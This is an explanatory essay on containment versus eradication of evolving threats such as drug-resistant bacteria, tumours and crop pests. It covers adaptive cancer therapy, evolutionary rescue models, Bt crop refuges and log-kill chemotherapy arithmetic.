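# Containment versus eradication as responses to evolving threats

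## Evolving threats and what it means to contain or eradicate them

Containment and eradication are opposed policies towards a harmful population that changes while people fight it. Examples include tumours, infections and crop pests. Families of malicious software, and perhaps AI systems that copy themselves outside human control, are also examples in a looser sense. Containment keeps the population at a size, or within a range, that its victims can tolerate. Eradication permanently reduces it to zero everywhere, so that people can stop fighting it.

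Some members of such a population survive a drug or poison that kills the rest, and the next generation descends from them. The choice between containment and eradication therefore involves more than weighing the harm a remnant does against the expense of removing it. One school favors containment, arguing that an all-out attack removes only the members that the treatment could have killed at any time and leaves those it cannot kill without competitors. The other favors eradication, arguing that a single survivor may be enough to restart the threat, so anything short of zero only postpones the problem.

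### One treatment, in numbers

Suppose a colony of 1,000 bacteria has enough food for only 1,000. Biologists call this limit the carrying capacity, or K. Of the 1,000 cells, 990 are susceptible to a certain antibiotic, meaning it kills them, and ten are resistant, meaning they survive it. While the colony is full, neither type can increase, because a new cell finds food only when an old one dies.

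Suppose a dose then kills 99 in every 100 susceptible cells and no resistant ones. About ten susceptible cells remain, along with the original ten resistant cells. The colony has shrunk by 98 per cent, so the treatment has gone very well by cell count, but the resistant share has risen from one in a hundred to one in two. When the drug wears off, there is food for another 980 cells. Both types double every generation, and in under six generations the colony is full again, with about 500 of each. A second dose of the same strength leaves five susceptible cells and 500 resistant ones. After the colony regrows, it holds about ten susceptible cells and 990 resistant ones, the reverse of the starting proportions, and a third dose would kill very few cells.

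In this example, the make-up of the colony shifted because one type of cell left more survivors under the drug than the other, not because any cell changed type. Biologists call this selection. Resistance matters only if it is inherited and strong enough. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) is a review that brings together research on endangered species and on drug resistance. Its glossary defines a type as resistant only if its numbers grow under conditions in which the original type declines, so a type that merely dies more slowly than others does not qualify.

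The variant supply is the rate at which new resistant types arise. It depends on how many births there are and how often a birth produces a resistant type. If one birth in 100,000 yields a resistant mutant, a colony of 1,000 with one birth per cell per generation produces one about every hundred generations, while a colony of ten million produces about a hundred each generation. The variant supply differs enormously between real populations. Alexander and colleagues put the mutation rate of plants and animals at roughly one in 100 million per letter of DNA per generation. For HIV they cite three in 100,000 per letter per replication, and the virus is so numerous in an untreated patient that any given single-letter change should arise many times a day. People write new versions of malicious software on purpose, so no mutation rate limits the supply.

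Resistance may also put cells at a disadvantage when there is no drug. Suppose that without the drug, resistant cells increase by only 80 per cent a generation while susceptible ones double. Starting from ten of each, six generations of regrowth then give 640 susceptible cells and 340 resistant ones, rather than equal numbers. This disadvantage is called the cost of resistance. It helps to explain why resistant types are usually rare before treatment, and why susceptible cells can become more common again when treatment stops. Some resistant types have little or no such disadvantage, however, and then a pause in treatment does not by itself restore the earlier proportions.

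*Impact of Resistance Development Mechanisms on Antibiotic Treatment Outcomes* (2025) puts these quantities into one pair of equations, for bacteria that become resistant through a single mutation. Write S for the number of susceptible cells, R for the number of resistant cells and N for the two together:

dS/dt = r₁S(1 − N/K) − μ₁S − εr₁S

dR/dt = r₂R(1 − N/K) − μ₂R + εr₁S

Here r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates of the susceptible and resistant cells when there is plenty of room. Resistance can put cells at a disadvantage, for example by making r₂ smaller than r₁. The drug kills the two types at rates μ₁ and μ₂, and ε is the chance of a resistance mutation. The factor (1 − N/K) approaches zero as the population fills its space. Susceptible cells have two opposite effects on R. They are part of N, so they take up room and slow the growth of resistant cells, but some also mutate into resistant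 cells, as the last term shows. Much of the debate over containment and eradication is about which effect is larger.

### The race between decline and adaptation

A treatment strong enough to make a population shrink does not always eradicate it, because a resistant type may take over first. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue when the adaptation saves the population from extinction. In *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, Orr and Unckless (2008) calculate how likely it is. Their model starts with N₀ individuals in a population that suddenly begins to shrink by a fraction r each generation. Each birth has a small chance u of producing a mutant with an advantage s over the rest, and s must exceed r for the mutant's descendants to increase. About N₀u/r such mutants appear before the population is gone, since a faster decline leaves fewer births. Most of their lines die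 out by chance, and each has a probability of only about 2(s − r) of lasting. The chance that new mutations rescue the population is therefore roughly 1 − exp[−2N₀u(s − r)/r]. For 10,000 individuals declining by 1 per cent a generation, with a mutation chance of one in a million and an advantage of 3 per cent, the chance of rescue is 3.9 per cent. If the decline is 2 per cent, it drops to 1 per cent. Small populations therefore usually die out, but a million individuals declining by 1 per cent a generation would have a 98 per cent chance of rescue, and tumours and infections often contain far more cells than that.

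The variant that rescues a population may also be present already, as in the colony of bacteria. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, found that existing variants are a more likely source of rescue than new mutations when their starting share of the population is greater than u/r. Where resistance is complete, killing susceptible individuals faster reduces the number of new mutants, because there are fewer births, but it does not affect the resistant individuals present at the start. The chance of rescue also depends on how much the variant reduced fitness before the change. In the 2008 calculations, with the 1 per cent decline and the other figures unchanged, a variant that had reduced fitness by 1 per cent had a 2.2 per cent chance of saving the population, compared with 10.5 per cent for one that had not reduced fitness and so could drift to higher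 numbers.

Laboratory microbes have shown evolutionary rescue many times, but evidence from the wild is harder to get because it requires documenting a decline, a genetic change during the decline, and a recovery caused by that change. *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change*, a 2026 University of British Columbia announcement, reports the first case of wild plants evolving fast enough to rebound from extreme drought. The plant is the scarlet monkeyflower of western North America. The study's 2024 preprint, *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought* by Anstett, Anstett and colleagues, tracks 19 populations through the drought of 2012 to 2015. Fifteen were on course to decline during the drought. Afterwards, 14 of the 19 were growing again, while three had died out within the area surveyed. Among the populations with genetic records, those that had shifted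 most towards drought-associated gene variants tended to grow fastest after the drought. The genetic comparison covers at most 11 populations and shows only a correlation, but rain alone is a difficult explanation because the weather of the recovery years did not predict which populations recovered. The same process that conservationists hope for in threatened species causes treatment failure in medicine and farming.

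### Control, elimination, eradication and extinction

Public health has the most careful vocabulary for how far a campaign is meant to go, which it developed because people had been using the same words for different aims. "Eradication", for example, had meant both the extinction of a germ and merely a halt in its transmission within one area. The Dahlem Workshop, a scientific meeting held in March 1997, distinguished the terms by what falls to zero, where it does so, and whether the work can then stop. *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) sets out these distinctions.

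| Term | What the campaign achieves | Where | Must measures continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases, illness or deaths fall to an acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | Cases of the disease fall to zero | A defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | Infections with the agent fall to zero | A defined area | Yes, to prevent its return | Measles, poliomyelitis |
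| Eradication | Infections fall to zero permanently | The whole world | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists | Nature and laboratories | Nothing remains to act on | None |

A country that has eliminated measles must keep vaccinating because travellers can bring the virus in from abroad. Only eradication allows every country to stop such measures, and that saving is what makes the last and most expensive stage of a campaign worth paying for. Smallpox has been eradicated, since nobody catches it any more, but it is not extinct, because laboratories still hold the virus.

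Some disagreement over the terms remained. A year later, a working group at a conference in Atlanta proposed replacing "elimination" with "regional eradication", in a text published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Health agencies also use "elimination" more loosely. The Carter Center, an American health charity, notes that the word is sometimes used when a disease is "no longer a public health problem" because it has fallen below a chosen level, such as one case of leprosy per 10,000 people. Under the Dahlem definitions that is control, however low the number, because infection persists and control measures must continue.

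### Two meanings of containment

The Dahlem list does not include "containment", and other fields use the word in senses that are easy to confuse. In medicine it can mean holding a population at a tolerated size. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* (Hansen, Woods and Read, 2017), a mathematical study of drug resistance in tumours and infections, defines an "acceptable burden" as the largest number of cancer cells or germs with which a patient still counts as healthy. Under containment, the doctor gives just enough drug to keep the total at or below that level, deliberately leaving as many drug-susceptible cells alive as the patient can bear. Aggressive treatment, the usual practice, removes all the susceptible cells as fast as possible. In plant health, containment limits a pest's territory rather than its numbers. The IPPC Secretariat's *Explanatory document on ISPM 5 (Glossary of Phytosanitary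 Terms)* (2025), the annotated vocabulary of the international plant-protection treaty, defines it as measures in and around an infested area that stop a pest from spreading. In both fields, containment is an alternative to eradication that leaves the population alive.

In computer security, containment is a temporary step before eradication. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, such as by quarantining malicious software or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. Responders then eradicate the threat by deleting the software, disabling the stolen accounts and dealing with the weaknesses that let the intruder in. NIST also describes teams that steer attackers into a closed environment to watch them, but it treats this as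 a delay to both containment and eradication, and warns that the delay can be dangerous.

The meaning of "eradication" also varies between fields. A company that has removed an intruder from every machine it owns has eradicated the incident in NIST's terms, even though the same malware may still be running on thousands of machines elsewhere. In public health, that result would count as elimination, and measures to prevent a return would continue. So a security team that promises to "contain and eradicate" a threat may not be promising either of the policies that the two schools disagree about.

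### Where the two schools part

Supporters of containment and supporters of eradication both accept that treatment selects for resistance. They disagree about what this implies, and their disagreement depends on three factual questions, whose answers may differ between threats.

The case for containment depends on spared susceptible cells holding back resistant ones by competing with them for food and space. If they do, killing all the susceptible cells causes a burst of growth among the resistant ones, which cancer researchers call competitive release. Adaptive therapy, in which doctors pause and resume a cancer drug according to the tumour's response, tries to avoid that burst. But every spared cell could also give rise to resistant cells. Hansen and colleagues point out that medicine has assumed this supply of resistant cells matters most, for over a century in treating infections and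 for about fifty years in treating cancer. Their own analysis supports neither containment nor eradication as a general rule. Which does better depends on how large a population the patient can tolerate and how many resistant cells are present when treatment begins. Where the two types live apart, or where space is practically unlimited, spared susceptible cells don't restrain resistant ones and only add to their supply.

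An attack that wipes out its target before resistance spreads leaves no resistant survivors. Hansen and colleagues grant that aggressive treatment clears an infection that contains no resistance, and they study cases in which some is already present. Variety within the target makes it harder to wipe out. *Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* (2025) models a treatment that switches between antibiotics chosen so that resistance to one leaves a cell especially vulnerable to the next. The chance of wiping out the population depended largely on whether it contained anything besides the dominant resistant type, and even a small fraction of other types lowered that chance substantially. Eradication also has practical requirements. Dowdle lists three main signs that a disease is eradicable: a measure that interrupts its transmission, a test that can detect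 infections capable of spreading it, and the lack of any refuge for the agent in other animals or in the environment. Without an adequate test, health officials may end a campaign early because they wrongly believe the disease is gone.

Containment has no end date, so the contained population has to stay tolerable year after year. Hansen and colleagues assume that an acceptable burden exists, though they name bacterial meningitis as a disease for which there is none. Other bacteria live in people's guts for life without causing harm. Even where an acceptable level exists, a population held below it keeps reproducing. In the colony with one resistant birth in 100,000, a population held at 1,000 will produce a new resistant type about once in a hundred generations, a risk that eradicating the colony would remove. Containment also exerts selective pressure. Hansen and colleagues raise the possibility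 that it favours cells that compete well in a crowd and reproduce slowly, which would make the population easier to tolerate. But it could also favour members that escape notice or do more damage at the same numbers, and then a count that never rises would be poor evidence of safety.

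## The case for containment: sparing the susceptible to restrain the resistant

Farmers adopted containment before doctors considered it. Arizona State University's *From food crops to cancer clinics* reports that farmers faced pesticide-resistant insects some forty years before cancer researchers recognised, in the 1940s, that drug resistance was a central obstacle to treatment. Many farmers now practise integrated pest management, in which they accept that some pests will survive and try to keep them too few to ruin the crop. In 2009 Robert Gatenby, a radiologist at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, argued in *Nature* that doctors should treat incurable cancers the same way.

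### Cancer as a pest problem

In *Don't cure cancer, stabilize it*, a Scientific American interview about the essay, Gatenby describes the usual approach as a search for an "antibiotic" against cancer. Doctors give as much of a drug as the patient can bear, known as the maximum tolerated dose, in the shortest possible time. But Gatenby's mathematical models suggested that a tumour always contains some cells that resist the treatment. A high dose kills the susceptible cells, and the resistant ones take over their share of the oxygen, glucose and space, an effect called competitive release.

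Gatenby therefore proposes that doctors choose a tumour size at which the patient can live well, scan the tumour regularly, and give only enough drug to keep it at that size, rather than trying to kill as many cells as possible. Oncologists normally welcome a shrinking tumour, but Gatenby argues that shrinkage may be bad news, because the susceptible cells that died were holding back the resistant ones.

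The proposal applies only to cancers that doctors cannot cure. Gatenby argues that if doctors have treated hundreds of patients for cure and cured none of them, they should at some point stop trying to cure the disease. Reviewers of a grant application responded, in his words, with "a mixture of horror and contempt", mostly because they thought patients and physicians would never accept a treatment that did not aim at a cure. Such reluctance would make a trial hard to run, but it has no bearing on whether the biology is right.

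### The rule that infections be hit hard

Gatenby contrasts cancer with infection on the assumption that an all-out attack suits infections. Read, Day and Huijben (2011) dispute that assumption in *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy*. Among other things, they question the familiar advice to finish a course of drugs even after the symptoms have gone, which is based on the idea that germs killed quickly have less time to produce resistant mutants. They accept that rapid elimination can have this effect, but argue that it also gives the greatest possible advantage to any resistant germs already in the patient. For a broad range of diseases, they say, neither theory nor evidence shows that the first effect is larger.

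*Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (Huijben, Bell and colleagues, 2013) treats the choice of regimen as a matter for experiment, because the two effects work in opposite directions. It does not show that low doses are better. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) concludes that, because of this opposition, the risk that resistance emerges typically rises with the dose to a single peak and then falls. If so, a cautious dose in the middle of the range that doctors can use may be the worst choice, and the best is at one end: either the highest dose the patient can bear or the lowest that still keeps the patient well.

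### Refuges in insect-resistant crops

The best-known containment policy in farming applies to crops engineered to produce Bt toxin, a bacterial protein that kills certain insects when they eat the plant. Growers plant part of their land with crops that lack the toxin, creating a refuge where susceptible insects survive. The toxic plants are supposed to deliver as high a dose as possible, which seems odd in a policy meant to spare some of the pests.

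Insects inherit two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The strategy is designed for cases where a larva with one resistant copy can survive a weak dose but not a strong one, and only a larva with two resistant copies can survive both. Suppose that one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant and that ten million larvae feed on the toxic crop. About 20,000 of them have one resistant copy, and about ten have two. All of these would survive a weak dose, but only the ten would survive a strong one.

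If those ten resistant moths can mate only with each other, all their offspring will have two resistant copies, and the toxin will be useless against them. But if half a million moths from a refuge are flying at the same time, nearly all of the ten will mate with a susceptible partner. Their offspring will have only one resistant copy each, and the strong dose will kill them. The dose and the refuge depend on each other, because a weak dose would let these mixed offspring live, and there would be hardly any of them without a refuge.

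In remarks quoted by the blog Futurismic, Gatenby has explained adaptive therapy with a simpler version of this policy, in which a farmer sprays three-quarters of a field and lets susceptible pests spread back from the unsprayed quarter. *Lessons from oncology* (Huijben, Boampong and colleagues, 2026) also groups refuges with adaptive therapy, because both aim at control instead of eradication. But a refuge dilutes resistance through mating, whereas adaptive therapy relies on susceptible cells crowding resistant ones. Cancer cells reproduce mostly without sex, as Huijben and colleagues note, so a spared cancer cell cannot make its resistant neighbour's offspring susceptible.

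The success of refuges is therefore only weak evidence for containing tumours, though the evidence that refuges delay resistance is fairly good. Nobody has tested them in randomised field experiments lasting several years, presumably because many independent farms are hard to coordinate and growers would bear the losses. The best evidence comes from comparing regions. Resistance came late or not at all where growers combined high doses with refuges, and quickly where they did not. One of the pests involved, the pink bollworm of cotton, later became the target of an eradication campaign.

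### How much time crowding buys

A short calculation gives the size of the benefit from crowding. Suppose that resistance has no cost, so that both types grow at the same rate r when uncrowded, that the drug does not harm resistant cells, and that no new mutants appear. The earlier equation for resistant cells then reduces to

dR/dt = rR(1 − N/K)

Treatment begins with N₀ cells, of which R₀ are resistant. It fails when the number of resistant cells reaches N₀, because from then on no dose can keep the population at or below its starting size.

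Under containment, the doctor holds the total at N₀ by killing one susceptible cell for every resistant cell added. N then stays at N₀, the bracket is a constant, and the resistant cells multiply exponentially at the reduced rate r(1 − N₀/K). They reach N₀ after

t(containment) = ln(N₀/R₀) / [r(1 − N₀/K)]

Under an ideal aggressive treatment, all the susceptible cells vanish at once, so N is the same as R, and the equation becomes dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K). In this case the ratio R/(K − R), which compares occupied with empty space, grows exponentially at rate r. It starts at R₀/(K − R₀) and has to reach N₀/(K − N₀), which takes

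t(aggressive) = (1/r) ln[N₀(K − R₀) / (R₀(K − N₀))]

The table gives both times for a population in which one cell in a hundred is resistant at the start.

| Starting size | Time under containment | Time under aggressive treatment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of K | 5.1/r | 4.7/r | 1.09 |
| 50% of K | 9.2/r | 5.3/r | 1.74 |
| 80% of K | 23.0/r | 6.2/r | 3.7 |

Containing the population at half the carrying capacity keeps the resistant cells growing at half speed throughout. If the susceptible cells disappear, the resistant ones start with almost all the space free and slow down only as they approach N₀. At a tenth of the carrying capacity, crowding is so slight that sparing the susceptible cells slows the resistant ones by only 10 per cent, and the patient gains almost nothing.

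Containment gains more time when resistance is rarer. If one cell in 10,000 is resistant at the start and the population is at half its carrying capacity, the times become 18.4/r under containment and 9.9/r under eradication, so containment gains 8.5/r instead of 3.9/r. As resistance becomes rarer still, the ratio of the two times approaches a limit of 1/(1 − N₀/K), which is 2 for a population at half its carrying capacity and only 1.11 for one at a tenth.

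The calculation does not require resistant cells to be weaker than susceptible ones. Gatenby's early work on adaptive therapy did assume such a weakness, but the evidence for it is mixed. Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, found that resistant ovarian cancer cells were less fit. Strobl, West and colleagues, in *Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy*, describe a breast cancer cell line whose resistant form had multiplied 50 per cent more slowly than the susceptible form in earlier experiments. When they grew the cells in three-dimensional clusters, the resistant form grew faster than the susceptible one, but it lost that advantage when they reduced the glucose. The same mutation may therefore put cells at a disadvantage in one part of a tumour but not in another.

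### The general result, in days

The formulas above assume a particular pattern of growth. Viossat and Noble (2021), in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, proved a more general result for any model in which resistant cells grow no faster when there are more susceptible cells, the drug does not harm resistant cells, and mutations after the start of treatment are too few to matter. In such models, holding a tumour at a given size keeps it from outgrowing that size for at least as long as any other treatment could. Of the treatments that eventually remove all the susceptible cells, the worst is the one that removes them on the first day.

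The idea of the proof is to compare treatments when the tumour has the same number of resistant cells, R. Under containment at N₀, it also has N₀ − R susceptible cells, the most it can have without exceeding N₀. The next resistant cell therefore takes at least as long to appear as under any other treatment that keeps the tumour within N₀. The same is true of each later resistant cell, so the total time is also at least as long.

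The time containment gains depends on how strongly the cells compete. For their main figures, Viossat and Noble use the Gompertz growth law, which earlier studies had found to describe tumours better than the logistic law used above. Under it, each cell's growth rate is proportional to ln(K/N), so crowding slows growth even when a tumour fills only a small part of its possible space. Their example tumour begins with ten billion cells, about 230,000 of them resistant, and fills a two-hundredth of its carrying capacity of two trillion. Resistant cells in the contained tumour still start out growing at only a third of the speed they would have alone. Ideal containment keeps the tumour from outgrowing its starting size for 340 days, against 186 days if the susceptible cells vanish at once. With the same cell numbers, the logistic law would give containment an advantage of about half of 1 per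 cent.

That last comparison is a little unfair, since a modeller would normally choose a different carrying capacity for the logistic law to fit the same tumour. But when Viossat and Noble adjusted the parameters so that untreated tumours grew at similar speeds under each law, the logistic law still predicted smaller gains, and a third law, with stronger competition, predicted larger ones. The direction of the effect is secure wherever their assumptions hold, but its size is unknown for any tumour whose internal competition nobody has measured.

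Real doses also have an upper limit, and real drugs take time to work. The next table shows what Viossat and Noble predict when the maximum tolerated dose halves a fully susceptible tumour in the time it would take to double untreated. They set the largest tolerable size at 70 billion cells and the lethal size at 500 billion.

| Treatment | Days until the tumour outgrows its starting size | Days until it outgrows the tolerable size | Days until it reaches the lethal size |
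|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77 | 226 |
| Maximum tolerated dose throughout | 236 | 314 | 463 |
| Containment at the starting size | 318 | 418 | 568 |
| Maximum dose, switched on and off between half the starting size and the full size | 317 | 398 | 547 |
| Containment at the tolerable size | 0 | 580 | 767 |

Doctors have tried something close to the on-off version in a small prostate cancer trial, and in the model it works almost as well as continuous adjustment. Letting the tumour grow to its tolerable size before treating it adds most to survival, because a bigger tumour is more crowded. By the same logic, holding the tumour just below its lethal size would give the longest survival, but Viossat and Noble call this extremely dangerous because a doctor who slightly overestimated that size would kill the patient.

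In every row the tumour eventually kills the patient. The spared cells slow the resistant ones without stopping them, and containment ends once the last susceptible cell has gone. Viossat and Noble also worked out when containment could last for ever. Unless the tumour is harmless anyway, each susceptible cell has to crowd a resistant cell more than another resistant cell does, and by enough to make the resistant cells decline while the tumour is still a tolerable size. In this example, if resistant cells on their own could fill the same space as susceptible ones, each susceptible cell would have to crowd a resistant cell about 29 times as much as another resistant cell does. Containment in this model therefore only delays failure, unless resistant cells are extremely sensitive to crowding by susceptible ones.

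### The danger of new mutants

Spared susceptible cells keep producing resistant mutants. Hansen and colleagues weighed this danger against the benefit of crowding resistant cells and found the point where the two are equal.

Suppose a doctor holds the total at P, with ε again the chance of a resistance mutation. In the simplest case, where resistance has no cost, each spared susceptible cell slows the growth of the resistant population by rR/K through crowding, and adds εr(1 − P/K) to it through mutation. The two are equal when

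R = ε(K − P)

Hansen and colleagues call this number the balance threshold. The spared cells restrain resistance on the whole if there are more resistant cells than this, and promote it if there are fewer. With a carrying capacity of 20 billion cells, a population held at 10 billion, and one resistant mutant in every million births, the threshold is 10,000 resistant cells, or one in a million of the population. By this measure, a tumour that already contains 100,000 resistant cells is a good candidate for containment. In a tumour with no resistant cells, the susceptible cells have nothing to restrain and can only do harm.

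If the patient can tolerate only a very small population, fewer than about εK cells (20,000 in this example), sparing susceptible cells never helps, and aggressive treatment is better even if it will eventually fail. If the resistant cells exceed the threshold when containment would begin, containment always lasts longer. Between these two cases, the spared cells first speed up resistance and later slow it down, so the better strategy depends on whether the time gained later exceeds the time lost at the beginning. Hansen and colleagues found that containment could delay failure more than 2.5 times as long as aggressive treatment when the patient could tolerate 80 per cent of the size at which the resistant population would stop growing by itself.

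A cost of resistance can strengthen or weaken the case for containment, depending on its form. If resistant cells reproduce more slowly, the threshold rises, because crowding has less growth to suppress while susceptible cells keep producing mutants at the same rate. If resistant cells are instead more sensitive to crowding, the threshold falls and containment becomes the better choice in more cases.

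The threshold also explains why Viossat and Noble could leave out new mutations. If one birth in a million in their example tumour produced a resistant mutant, the initial slowing from crowding would be more than forty times as large as the supply of resistant cells from mutation. They checked that random mutations during treatment made little difference to their results, but did not examine mutations caused by the treatment itself. *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* (Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) examines these mutations. Drugs that raise the mutation rate produce extra resistant cells while killing susceptible ones, and in its model the chance of a cure is greatest at an intermediate dose, which counts against the maximum dose even when a cure is the goal.

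The analysis by Hansen and colleagues is hard for doctors to apply because the choice of treatment depends on the number of resistant cells at the start, which tests often cannot detect. They argue that containment can leave a patient worse off even when aggressive treatment is bound to fail, because containment can fail even sooner if the number of resistant cells is below the threshold.

### Where the argument holds

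The case for containment is strongest when resistance is already present and a cure is unlikely. The formulas, however, predict the largest gains when resistant cells are rare. Belkhir, Thomas and Roche (2021), in *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment*, point out that a tumour with few resistant cells responds well to almost any treatment, and is also the kind that aggressive treatment is most likely to cure. The time such a patient could gain from containment has to be weighed against the chance of a cure, which containment gives up. The formulas don't include that chance because they assume that some resistant cells will survive any treatment.

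Competition must also be strong where the resistant cells are. Strobl and colleagues simulated on-off treatment of prostate tumours under logistic growth. When 1 per cent of the cells were resistant at the start, the gain over continuous treatment ranged from 3 to 104 days, depending mainly on how crowded the tumour was. With 0.1 per cent it ranged from 19 to 211 days. With 10 per cent there was no gain, because the tumour never shrank enough to trigger a pause, so treatment was continuous. In *Conditional success of adaptive therapy*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on-off treatment did worse than the maximum dose in some tumours, typically those that were small for the space available, whatever thresholds they chose for stopping and restarting.

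Real tumours are also less evenly mixed than they are in the equations. Robert Noble explains in *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy*, by West, Kim and colleagues, that if a tumour grows mainly at its edge, a few resistant cells in the interior may be stuck there for lack of space, while the same cells at the edge would be free to spread. Experiments in dishes and in mice have also shown that some cancer cells help others to grow, so sparing susceptible cells is a mistake if they help resistant ones in this way.

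Partial resistance also weakens the argument for containment, which assumes that the drug has no effect on resistant cells and that only crowding by susceptible cells can restrain them. If a high enough dose does slow resistant cells, Viossat and Noble find that it may be better to switch to the maximum dose before containment fails than to continue with containment alone. The argument is also less clear when cells can move back and forth between susceptible and resistant states. Pauses in treatment may let some resistant cells become susceptible again, but if the drug itself triggers the change to resistance, resistance can appear much faster than it would through mutation.

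The patient must also be able to live with the tumour. A large tumour maintained for months may spread to other organs, cause wasting, or produce more aggressive cells. The calculations of time to failure leave out these risks, as well as the main offsetting benefit of containment, the lower toxicity of smaller or less frequent doses. Because the clinical evidence is limited, Viossat and Noble recommend that trials begin by holding tumours at their initial size or another fairly low size, even though their model predicts longer survival at larger sizes.

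Containment also depends on good measurement. In the model, a fixed low dose can work almost as well, but only if the doctor happens to choose the right one, which differs between patients and is not known in advance. A dose that is slightly too high or too low can work much less well than the best one. Adjusting the dose to the tumour's response avoids this problem, provided there is something reliable to measure. In prostate cancer, doctors use the blood level of a protein called PSA, which roughly tracks the size of the tumour. They do not need to count resistant cells to carry out containment, although, as the balance threshold shows, they would need some idea of the number to know whether to begin.

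A further assumption is that a small population grows at least as fast, cell for cell, as a large one. Some populations grow more slowly per member when they are small, because their members depend on one another, and below a certain size they may die out on their own. Biologists call this an Allee effect. Fred Adler, writing in the survey by West and colleagues, reports that a strong Allee effect reverses the usual result in models of adaptive therapy. Aggressive treatment can push the whole tumour, including its resistant cells, below the critical size, whereas adaptive therapy stops too early and may do hardly better than no treatment. Cancer cells in laboratory dishes have shown signs of an Allee effect, but its strength in patients is unknown.

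## The case for eradication: when one survivor can restart the threat

Mouse leukaemia has no size below which it reliably dies out. Furth and Kahn showed in 1937 that a single transplanted leukaemia cell could kill a mouse. In 1964 Howard Skipper, Frank Schabel and W. S. Wilcox published a theory of treatment based on this fact and their own experiments. DeVita and Chu (2008), in *A History of Cancer Chemotherapy*, credit Skipper with the idea that a cure requires killing every leukaemia cell, and say that this work led doctors to use cancer drugs more aggressively.

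### Why killing 99.999 per cent can fail

Nobody could count a few leukaemia cells in a living mouse, so Skipper's group inferred the number from the day the animal died. Dykes and Waud explain the method in *Murine L1210 and P388 Leukemias*, using L1210, the standard mouse leukaemia of the period. After an injection of 100,000 cells into the abdomen, half the mice die within 8.8 days. The cells double about every eight hours, or increase tenfold in 1.1 days, so a mouse given a tenth as many cells lives about 1.1 days longer. If a drug postpones death by 3.4 days, after allowing for the length of the treatment, it has killed about 99.9 per cent of the cells. A drug that left one of the 100,000 cells alive would postpone death by less than six days.

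*Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* (Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues, 2023) describes the central experiment, in which Skipper and colleagues gave some leukaemic mice a low dose every day and others a single high dose. The single dose killed more of the leukaemia and was more likely to cure the mice, even though the daily doses added up to more drug. Skipper and colleagues explained this with what became known as the log-kill law, which states that a given dose kills a fixed fraction of the cells, not a fixed number. A dose that reduces a million cells to a thousand will also reduce a thousand to one. They concluded that doctors who hope for a cure should give the maximum tolerated dose as often as side effects allow.

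Wilkoff (1968), in *Kinetics of the Effect of Vincristine Sulfate on the Reproductive Integrity*, gives a reason why a fixed fraction of cells is killed by each dose of vincristine, a drug that acts around the time cells divide. One dose stays at a lethal concentration in a mouse for perhaps 30 to 40 minutes, while the leukaemia cells take about 12 hours to double. The dose therefore kills only the cells in the vulnerable phase at the time, and their share is much the same in a large population as in a small one.

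### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

Suppose a patient has a trillion (10¹²) leukaemia cells, each round of treatment kills 99.9 per cent of them, and the survivors do not multiply between rounds. After n rounds the expected number of survivors is

m = 10¹² × 0.001ⁿ

If each cell lives or dies independently of the others, the chance that none survives is about e^(−m).

| Rounds | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
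|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 million | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 4 | 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The first round kills 999 billion cells and the fourth kills about 999, but only the fourth and fifth rounds give the patient any real chance of a cure. According to Chest of Books' *Drugs Attack Cell Populations*, a chapter from an old guide to cancer research, doctors at the time could not ordinarily measure fewer than a billion cancer cells. The disease in this example would therefore become undetectable at about the end of the first round, and a doctor who stopped treatment then would leave a billion cells behind.

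Regrowth between rounds makes a cure harder. If the survivors double three times before each new round, about 500 cells remain after four rounds and about four after five, and it takes a sixth round to raise the chance of a cure to 97 per cent. If each round killed only 90 per cent, the same regrowth would mean the number of cells fell by only 20 per cent a round, and an even chance of a cure would take more than a hundred rounds. At that kill rate, tenfold regrowth between rounds would cancel out the treatment.

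A surviving cell does not always cause a relapse. Wilkoff notes that the drug may only have to reduce the number of leukaemia cells to a level that the body's own defences can clear. A lone cell may also die before it divides. But this leaves little margin for error. If each survivor's descendants have a 50 per cent chance of dying out, one survivor causes a relapse half the time, and ten do so 99.9 per cent of the time.

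### Where the fixed fraction fails

For drugs that kill cells in a vulnerable phase, the fraction killed depends more on how long the drug is present than on the size of any one dose. When Wilkoff kept leukaemia cells in vincristine for 24 hours, a weak solution killed about as many as one 300 times stronger, because nearly all the cells had time to enter the vulnerable phase. Dykes and Waud report a similar result in mice with cytarabine, a drug that blocks the copying of DNA. A single huge dose killed 99.9 per cent of the leukaemia but did not cure it. Small doses every three hours for a day, repeated at four-day intervals, cured it with less than a quarter of the total amount.

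Most human tumours also differ from L1210. Drago and Norton point out in *Cancer Growth Kinetics Inform the Design of Chemotherapy Regimens* that L1210 grows exponentially and responds very well to drugs, whereas human solid tumours slow down as they grow. In the 1970s, Larry Norton and Richard Simon proposed that treatment kills a fraction of the tumour proportional to its current growth rate. A small tumour grows faster for its size, so it should lose a larger fraction to the same dose, but it also recovers faster. Norton and Simon therefore recommended leaving less time between rounds of treatment.

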